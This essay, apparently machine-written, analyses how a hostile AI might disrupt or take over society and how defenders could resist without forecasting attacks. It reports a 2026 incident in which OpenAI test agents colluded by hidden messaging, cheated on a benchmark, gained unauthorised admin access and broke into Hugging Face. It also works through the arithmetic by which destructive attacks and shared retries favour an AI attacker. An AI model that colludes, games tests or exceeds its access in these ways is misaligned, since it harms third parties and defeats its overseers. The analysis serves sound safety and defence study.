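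Christiano presents this as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AI systems that are both capable and faithful to them, and then couldn't copy a strategy that requires one. Another is that people may be easier to persuade of some views than others, which would help whoever holds those views.

Destructive strategies are an exception because AIs and people are vulnerable to different things. An AI that cares only about paperclips, to use Christiano's example, could threaten to spread a disease or ruin the ecosystems that people need. People couldn't make the same threat in return, because neither would harm the AI. Christiano notes that people could also have the advantage, since machines depend on complex infrastructure that people could live without.

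Destruction can also raise an attacker's share of what remains. Suppose an AI controls 1 unit of resources and people control 99. An attack destroys half of the AI's resources and 99.9 percent of people's, leaving the AI with 0.5 units and people with about 0.1. The AI's share has risen from 1 to 83 percent, although the world has lost more than 99 percent of its resources. At 10 percent growth a year, the AI would regain its losses in a little over seven years. People can't copy the strategy after the attack because they no longer have the means. They would have had to strike first, and to do that they would have needed to know that the AI existed and was hostile.

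Defenders of the assumption reply that it requires only that some equally good strategy be available to people, not that they copy each move after seeing it. Christiano's exceptions already allow for cases like this one. The assumption is probably most useful in slow contests over money, technology and influence, where the majority can see what works and has time to adopt it. An AI that wanted to win such a contest by growth alone would have to keep its advantage from spreading. A sudden attack leaves the majority no time to adopt what works, and an AI with a small share of the world's resources would have more reason to choose one.

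### Harm that falls on the attacker

States gave up biological weapons partly because disease could spread to their own people. An AI can have a similar reason for restraint, even though it can't catch a disease. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, a pandemic that killed most of them would also shut down the AI that released it.

How strongly unpredictability restrains an AI depends on its goal. An AI that seeks a lasting takeover, or extinction in several stages, has to keep its infrastructure working through whatever disaster it causes. Unpredictability seriously hinders such an AI, which can't easily foresee which suppliers, cables and repair crews a collapsing society will lose. It would have good reason to prefer limited harm or, if it were patient enough, to wait until it no longer needed human workers. The restraint would weaken as robots took over more of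 the work in mines, factories and power stations.

An AI that wants only disruption or mass casualties has much less reason to hold back, since it can succeed even if it is destroyed. Threats of retaliation wouldn't deter it unless an early shutdown could prevent it from reaching its goal. An AI with a wide goal would therefore also tend to be indifferent to its own survival, so neither the need for long forecasts nor fear of the consequences would hold it back.

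## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

An attacker that needs only one success can tolerate an unreliable AI. How much this helps the attacker today depends on how often AI systems fail and whether their failures have anything in common.

### One success in ten tries

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, practice networks that imitate those of real organisations. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

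AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 between the two versions of the first model could be luck. If they were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five.

If every attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

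1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent,

while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006 percent. At 60 percent per attempt, the two figures are 99.99 percent and 0.6 percent. Doubling the model's success rate hardly changes the prospects of someone who needs one success, but makes ten successes in a row about a thousand times more likely.

Real attempts are not independent, though. AISI ran all ten against the same network, where the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes didn't, but another network might have a defence that stops it every time. Suppose the model always succeeds against 30 percent of networks and always fails against the rest. Its average success rate is still 30 percent, but ten attempts on one network now have only a 30 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker can get back to 97 percent by trying ten different networks, if any of them will do. An attacker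 that needs a particular network can't do this, so repeated attempts help more when the goal is wide.

Attempts also have a cost. Each run on the range could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A bigger cost was missing from the test, since nobody was defending the network and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. If half of all failed attempts led the defenders to shut the attacker out for good, its chance of ever succeeding would be

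0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent,

however many attempts it could afford. AISI accordingly does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended system.

The target on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is an industrial control system. The April version of the model failed there, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not the industrial part. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the number of steps in a plan is a poor guide to its difficulty. If the steps within each attack were equally hard and independent, the newer model's results would imply a 98 percent chance of success at each step of The Last Ones and 84 percent at each step of Cooling Tower.

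These results show that AI systems can carry out fairly long and precise plans under favorable conditions. The practice networks don't change while the model works, and the model sees the result of each command before choosing the next, so it can correct its mistakes and hardly needs to forecast. Both attacks also test only whether the model can reach a goal, not whether it can keep control of a network while the owners try to take it back.

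### Reliability and the length of a task

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, summarises a model's reliability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given chance of success. AISI uses the same idea for hacking. It estimates that, under a strict token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

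The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, on the same set of tasks. METR's method fits a curve in which the chance of success p depends on the task's length t as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.58. By the same curve, the model would succeed at one task in five when the tasks take a person about 52 hours. An agent that can live with four failures in every five attempts could therefore take on tasks about 115 times as long as one that can accept only one failure in five.

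The 52-hour figure is extrapolated well past the tasks METR could test reliably, so it is only a rough indication. The curve also doesn't distinguish a model that solves every task a fifth of the time, and so could succeed by retrying, from one that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and always fails the rest.

AI may take about a year longer to do a task reliably than to do it half the time. METR's 80 percent horizon is the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, and AISI calculates that it has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Consider a model that can complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time but has an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. Its successors would need 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at that rate, to complete the longer tasks 80 percent of the time.

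On some tasks, present models are already very reliable. AISI's set of self-contained hacking problems includes six that it expects would take an expert at least eight hours. Despite the limit on tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Six problems are too few to show how reliability changes with task length, and AISI has few human timings for them. But GPT-5.5's results suggest that this reliability isn't unique to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics of Anthropic's claims also point to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

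### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one running copy of a model that can use a computer. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities.

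METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

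The agents were trying to pass the test. Some of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but believed the scoring would reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find something that would help.

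OpenAI and the investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were not aiming to harm Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

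#### What the agents knew

Although the attack was a by-product, investigators who read the agents' reasoning found that many recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat. A few refused. Before these findings, in July, Fortune (2026) had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and had suggested that the models may not even have regarded their actions as cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to deceiving the automatic scoring.

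The break-in achieved nothing for the agents. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They had read a public description of the test and wrongly assumed that OpenAI followed it. The agents failed at their narrow goal because of that one mistake, while a company that had nothing to do with the test suffered a serious break-in.

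#### How far ahead they planned

The agents organised some of their work over days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but help the rest learn about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time.

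The attack grew out of a search for one dataset that might contain clues, and it doesn't look like the result of a long-range plan. On 10 July an agent found login details that other people had left exposed online, and the next morning it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and within hours the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The agent that had handed out many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's computers also ran the programs used in the test. When other agents found no sign of this, it seemed to lose interest.

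The agents tried something, looked at the result and told one another what to try next, so they rarely had to predict anything more than a few hours ahead. Limits on forecasting therefore offer little protection against this kind of attack.

Sharing also made repeated attempts more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a lone agent has a 1 percent chance of getting through each. It will complete all four once in 100 million attempts, on average. If 1,000 agents work on each stage and share whatever they find, the group needs only one success per stage, and it completes all four 99.98 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the group's chances, since copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, but it shows why a group may complete a long plan that none of its members could complete alone.

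The agents also coordinated poorly. They overwrote one another's work, and one that proposed a risky step gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

This was one incident, under unusual conditions. OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The investigators looked only at a period OpenAI had chosen and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

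### Random failures and consistent ones

If AI systems mostly failed at random, accidents would be a bigger worry than carefully aimed attacks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do, by putting the same question to a model at least 30 times and splitting its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is correct, so the error is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

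They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they applied a version of the formula to the probabilities a model gave each option. For programming problems, they compared which checks a model's code passed on different attempts.

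Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, errors in the longer half were more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn what the goal was before they learned to keep moving towards it.

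Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, long plans with little room for error will be especially hard for AI, because random errors build up unless something corrects them. The harm would then come from undirected disturbances, which most stable systems survive.

There is good reason to doubt that the results extend that far, because error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, and that share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, total error falls from 20 to 2, but variance's share rises from 20 to 50 percent. Such a model would be more dependable than before and better at carrying out a plan.

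The results also don't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers told the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, in proportion to the number of answers. The researchers point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt.

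The measure also concerns the outcome of a task with a known right answer, which differs somewhat from an attacker's goal. Two attackers can choose different methods and still have the same aim.

The Hugging Face incident looks more like bias than variance. The agents used many different methods and often got in one another's way, but most of them pursued the same unintended aim of cheating on the test. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat in complex ways had become more common during training, and that the training then rewarded them. Hägele and colleagues did not design their tasks to capture this kind of failure. They thought their tasks rewarded nearly what people wanted, and they worry that where the two differ, the difference will come to dominate the errors of more capable models. Their models were also much weaker than the ones in the incident. The study is therefore decent evidence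 about how models from 2025 went wrong on hard questions, but weak evidence that capable agents won't consistently pursue an unintended goal.

### How much further AI can forecast

AI has extended the range of weather forecasts by days, not months. In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AI model predicted the positions of tropical cyclones five days ahead about as accurately as a leading European system did three and a half days ahead. The model gained those 36 hours using data that forecasters already had. Gaining them through better measurement would have required starting data nearly three times as accurate, if errors in a cyclone's position doubled once a day.

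Better models can't extend forecasts beyond the limit set by measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim's 33-day forecasts relied on data about later weather, so they did not overcome this limit. AI weather models may help more with control than with long forecasts, because they need so little computing that a controller could compare thousands of possible interventions before each correction.

ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the better comparisons of how well AI models and people predict world events. Participants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Their score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an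 exceptional record in such contests, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026.

Matching the best human forecasters would be a real achievement, and an AI could forecast thousands of questions at once. But matching them would not show that AI can see further ahead than people, because a better score could come entirely from better estimates about next month. None of these models is five years old, so nobody has yet been able to check a five-year forecast by one. The evidence so far therefore doesn't suggest that AI has gained the foresight that a long plan without feedback would need.

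### Breaking and steering the same system

None of these tests directly compares disruption with precise control. A direct comparison would require giving the same AI the same system, asking it to cause a breakdown in some runs and a particular state in others, and counting the successes. AISI's ranges measure progress towards a takeover, so a model that merely crashed the network would presumably have failed. METR's tasks mostly ask for working software, and Hägele and colleagues measured errors but not how much harm they would do.

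The nearest thing to a comparison comes from inside OpenAI, where the agents heavily used an internal service that supplied them with software. On 4 July, their traffic unintentionally overloaded the service and it stopped working. The outage set the agents back because the repairs erased all their messages. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, the agents spent days trying to make it replace the test's programs with easier versions, but had not succeeded by 13 July.

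Agents broke the service by accident, which fits the claim that disruption takes less foresight than control. But they had already gained administrator access to the same service on 26 June, more than a week before the accident, and they gained it again on 13 July. They could sometimes meet a demanding goal when they could learn from each attempt how to improve the next. Nobody had set these goals as an experiment or recorded how much effort went into each, so we can't use the episode to judge how much easier disruption is for present AI systems, or whether the difference is shrinking as they become more reliable.

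## What defenders can do without forecasting the attack

Protecting something is usually a maintain goal, so the chance of failure grows over time. A civilisation with a 1 percent yearly chance of irreversible failure has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, the same as an AI ruler with a 1 percent yearly risk of overthrow. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the civilisation's defenders would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent and keep it there for the full century.

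This is a heavy burden, but meeting it doesn't necessarily require foresight. The defenders can lower the risk by predicting and preventing dangers, or by making the civilisation able to survive dangers that nobody predicted. They can also learn as they go, so that the risk falls from year to year. The calculation covers only irreversible failures. A power grid can fail every winter and still serve a city for a century if engineers restore it each time.

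### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), called the two approaches anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do harm. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear.

He had already drawn the distinction in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that possible dangers are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that proving something harmless means ruling out the possible ones one by one at great expense. He would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous and deal with the rest as they came. For energy, this meant relying on a variety of sources, so that if a change in the climate crippled solar power, for example, nuclear plants could make up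 some of the loss.

Wildavsky wanted to keep some anticipation, because relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond. Short (1990), reviewing his book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, says he preferred anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he recommended relying more on resilience, since a precaution against the wrong danger can do more harm than good.

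By this rule, the less predictable an attack is, the less its targets should spend on predicting it. But Wildavsky's version of resilience depends on trial and error. He wrote that people must "sample the unknown in small doses", which isn't possible with some dangers. People can learn from a minor reactor accident, but they might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

Short objects that Wildavsky undervalued anticipation, and credits some of the improvement in public health to extensive monitoring by governments. But monitoring doesn't fit neatly under either anticipation or resilience. A laboratory that tests sewage for new viruses looks for threats in advance, but it doesn't have to predict which virus will appear.

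### Making more conditions acceptable

The ecologist C. S. Holling described two meanings of resilience in the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). The first is the ability to return quickly to a usual state, and the second is the ability to absorb a large disturbance without becoming a different kind of system. A defender who wants the second kind tries to widen the system's basin of attraction, so that it can recover from more of the states an attack might produce.

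Reserves let defenders withstand a temporary loss of supply without forecasting its cause. A hospital with a generator and three days' fuel can get through any shorter outage. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off power for six hours. A hospital with one day's fuel could have kept running even if its staff didn't know whether hackers or a storm had caused the blackout.

Separating the parts of a system keeps a failure in one from spreading to the rest. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa put arriving ships under strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where officials let a ship carrying sick passengers dock, influenza killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of American Samoa had to know that a dangerous disease was spreading abroad, but he didn't have to predict which ship would bring it.

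Fast repair makes failures less likely to overlap, even when no one can predict them. Suppose a town has two pumps and loses its water only when both are broken at once. Each pump breaks about once a year, at random. If a repair takes a week, both pumps will be broken at the same time about once in 26 years. If it takes a day, this will happen about once in 180 years.

Defenders still need some information to plan these measures. The hospital can decide how much fuel to store by looking at how long past outages lasted. Such statistics are often useful even when nobody can forecast the next outage. They are a poor guide when an attacker can choose how long the outage lasts, because an attacker who knows that the hospital has three days' fuel will try to keep the power off for longer.

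### Backups and common causes

Redundancy means having several parts that can do the same job. If a system has three backups that each fail 10 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of an event that disables all three, such as a flood in the building where they stand. The probability of losing them all becomes

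0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percent.

The common cause makes total failure 21 times as likely. Buying more backups for the same building barely helps, because the probability cannot fall below 2 percent. Moving one of the three to another town would reduce the probability to about 0.3 percent, since the flood would then disable only two and the third would have to fail by itself.

Wildavsky recognised that redundancy works only if a part can fail without its backups failing too. Short adds that this condition is hard to meet in large systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

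In 2017, the shipping company Maersk had about 150 servers holding the directory that controlled access to its network. They constantly copied changes to one another so that any of them could replace the rest. The NotPetya attack wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network. Having many copies had protected the company against broken machines, but the servers all ran similar software on the same network, so one program could destroy them together.

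An intelligent attacker will look for a single flaw that makes several safeguards fail together, so defenders can't estimate their safety from past accidents alone. Backups that have failed independently for decades may all accept the same password. AI monitors can also share a flaw. If each of three monitors misses 10 percent of attacks, together they would miss 0.1 percent if their misses were independent, but three copies of one model might all miss the same 10 percent.

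Finding common causes of failure takes careful study of what the parts share, such as a supplier, a cable or a piece of code. Like knowledge of a stable system's weak directions, this knowledge stays valid until somebody changes the system. Defenders need it whether or not anyone can predict when an attack will come.

### Stopping any one step

If an attack has ten necessary steps, the defender can stop it by blocking any one of them. The attacker has the narrower goal, because all ten steps must succeed. If the defender has an independent 30 percent chance of blocking each step, the attack succeeds only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰), even though the defender will probably miss any given step and can't predict which one it will block.

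The defender's advantage shrinks when the attacker has other routes. If each ten-step route has a 2.8 percent chance of working, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 25 percent with ten routes and 94 percent with a hundred. The defender then has to block every route, so disrupting any single step is no longer enough.

But if all hundred routes pass through one further step, which the defender blocks 90 percent of the time, the attacker's chance of success falls from 94 to about 9 percent. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious orders, which hinders any plan that depends on buying that DNA, whoever is behind it. A laboratory with its own machine for making DNA can avoid these checks, so they are no longer a step that every attacker must pass.

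An attacker's goal affects how many routes it has. An AI that would be satisfied with any large disruption can choose among many targets, and its plan for each may need only a few steps. An AI that wanted to cause extinction would have fewer choices, and denying it any one of the capabilities on RAND's list would stop it. So blocking a single step helps least against an AI that seeks any large disruption, which is also the attacker that needs the least foresight.

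### When spending can replace forecasting

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio of costs, such as the three dollars an attacker might need to spend to overcome one dollar of defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

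One model describes an invasion across a border with ten possible points of attack. Neither side benefits from putting more than one unit of force at any point. The attacker breaks through only where it has more than twice the defender's force, and the amount that gets through is the attacker's force at that point minus twice the defender's. The defender can't anticipate where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as it can.

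As both sides spend more, the attacker at first gains by exploiting gaps, but the defender can eventually fill them. With one unit each, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point, and the attacker gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with five, nothing gets through.

In the model, a defender who knows where an attacker with one unit will strike can stop the attack with half a unit at that point. A defender who doesn't know needs half a unit at each of the ten points, or five units in total. That is ten times as much, but a defender with five units can stop the attack without knowing where it will come. Attackers have good reason to keep defenders uncertain. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign that made Germany spread its forces among several plausible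 landing places.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of software flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the defender will miss about 9 of the attacker's. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, then falls to about 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds them all. The defender never has to guess which flaw the attacker will use. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated.

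More spending doesn't always end up helping the defender. In a model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, a ship fires a fixed number of interceptors at each incoming missile. If it fires two, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, a missile has a 9 percent chance of getting through. An attack with 10 missiles then has a 61 percent chance of at least one hit, and an attack with 100 is almost certain to get one, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. The defender probably can't keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

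Defenders can do without forecasting only if they can cover everything that needs protection. A country's border and a program's flaws are limited, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to harm a society.

The defender also has to choose what to buy, which may require some foresight about technology. In their 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. They think the effects of having more of an existing weapon are easier to predict than the effects of a new kind of weapon, because armies learn how to use new weapons partly by trial and error.

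### Time to adapt

Defenders may not need to predict new weapons if they can adapt once they appear. Maxwell Tabarrok argues this from history in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. He notes that the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to tanks and aircraft. Computing power became vastly cheaper from the 1970s on, yet hackers didn't take over the internet. He suggests that new technology changes the balance between offense and defense less than people expect because every attacker also has something to defend.

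The follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, argues that forecasts of disaster usually assume that only the attacker will change. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its navy would adopt any defence that cost less than losing its carriers. The projected loss is therefore an upper limit on what the new weapon will cost the defender.

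*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives several reasons to doubt that this history is reassuring about AI. Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, since a strong defence can prolong a war and increase deaths, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage may also be enough, since many societies have been permanently conquered by an enemy whose advantage didn't last. An AI that took permanent control would need to be ahead only once. An AI that no longer needed human workers also might not have to defend itself against its own weapons.

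The second of these objections is the most serious for a defender who relies on adapting. Suppose a new kind of attack appears every ten years and has a 10 percent yearly chance of causing irreversible harm until defenders find an answer. If they take two years each time, they are exposed for 20 years in every century, and their chance of getting through the century without such harm is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If they take 60 days, the chance is about 84 percent. Defenders can make this improvement without foreseeing any of the attacks, but they must survive each one long enough to respond. A reader of Tabarrok's follow-up similarly argued that the balance can hold when attacks improve slowly compared with the time defenders need to adapt, but may break when attacks improve suddenly.

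Vaccines show how people can prepare to respond quickly without knowing what is coming. Researchers had developed the method behind the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 before anyone had seen the virus. In December 2020, British regulators authorised one of these vaccines 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. A vaccine developed that quickly would have saved many lives in 2020, but it would still be too slow against an attack that did its damage within weeks.

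### Whether a defender needs the attacker's abilities

Even if defenders don't have to predict a particular attack, they may need to be as capable as the attacker. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that an AI system needs broadly all of a hostile AI's capabilities to protect humanity from it indefinitely without doing lasting harm itself. For example, hackers and security experts both have to understand how software works and where it is likely to be weak. When one failure is enough to cause disaster, defenders have to find weaknesses before attackers reveal them. If the thesis is right, people couldn't use weak AI to defend themselves against strong AI.

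According to the same essay, the thesis might be wrong because a general measure can block a whole class of attacks. Formal verification does this for software, and using it takes different skills from hacking. A fire door is a simpler example. It slows both deliberate and accidental fires, and the person who installs it doesn't need to know how to start a fire.

Google has measured the effect of one such defense on Android, its phone operating system. Many serious software flaws are errors in handling memory, including the kind that helped the Morris worm spread. In 2019, Google's programmers began writing more of Android's new code in languages that prevent most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. The number of memory errors found each year also fell, from more than 200 to about 50. The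 programmers didn't have to predict which flaws attackers would look for, or even find the flaws they prevented. But attackers can still use other kinds of flaws, which are now the majority.

Defenders also have AI systems that find and repair flaws one by one. In 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which such systems had to work without human help. The seven finalists together found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. The results show that AI can do much of the repair as well as the search, although a contest with planted flaws can't show how many real attacks this would prevent.

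These results count against the strong form of the symmetry thesis, at least for software. A defender can gain a lot from measures that need less skill than the attacks they stop. The thesis is more convincing where no general barrier exists. For example, someone protecting people from an AI's attempts at persuasion can neither prove that a person has no weaknesses nor replace the faulty parts.

### When one defence invites another attack

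The Course Correct, a blog, began a 2026 series of essays on defence against AI and biotechnology by arguing that the offence-defence balance depends on who is attacking, whom they are attacking and what they want. A small country might easily stop an invader from taking half its territory but be unable to stop one that wanted all of it, because its forces would be spread too thin. Making the smaller invasion somewhat harder could then lead the invader to attempt the larger one. Garfinkel and Dafoe also define the balance relative to a particular goal and set of opponents.

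The essay accepts that defensive technology is attractive because nobody can forecast well how new technology will develop, but it shows that building a defence can also require a forecast. In its main example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out an invading neighbour. Another neighbour has contagious weapons, which it hasn't used because the disease could spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that risk, so they keep out the invader but make a worse war with the second neighbour more likely.

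The example is invented, so we can't infer from it how often defences backfire like this, but it shows a weakness in the idea that defenders can do without foresight. Reserves, backups and repair crews work much the same way whatever goes wrong, but an intelligent opponent may change its plans in response to them. The builders in the example could have protected themselves by allying with the second neighbour, but only if they had known about its weapons or thought to ask what their walls would change.

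A government that vaccinated only its own people against a disease would have less to fear from releasing it. If every country had the vaccine, the disease would be much less useful as a weapon, and nobody would need to predict which government might use it.
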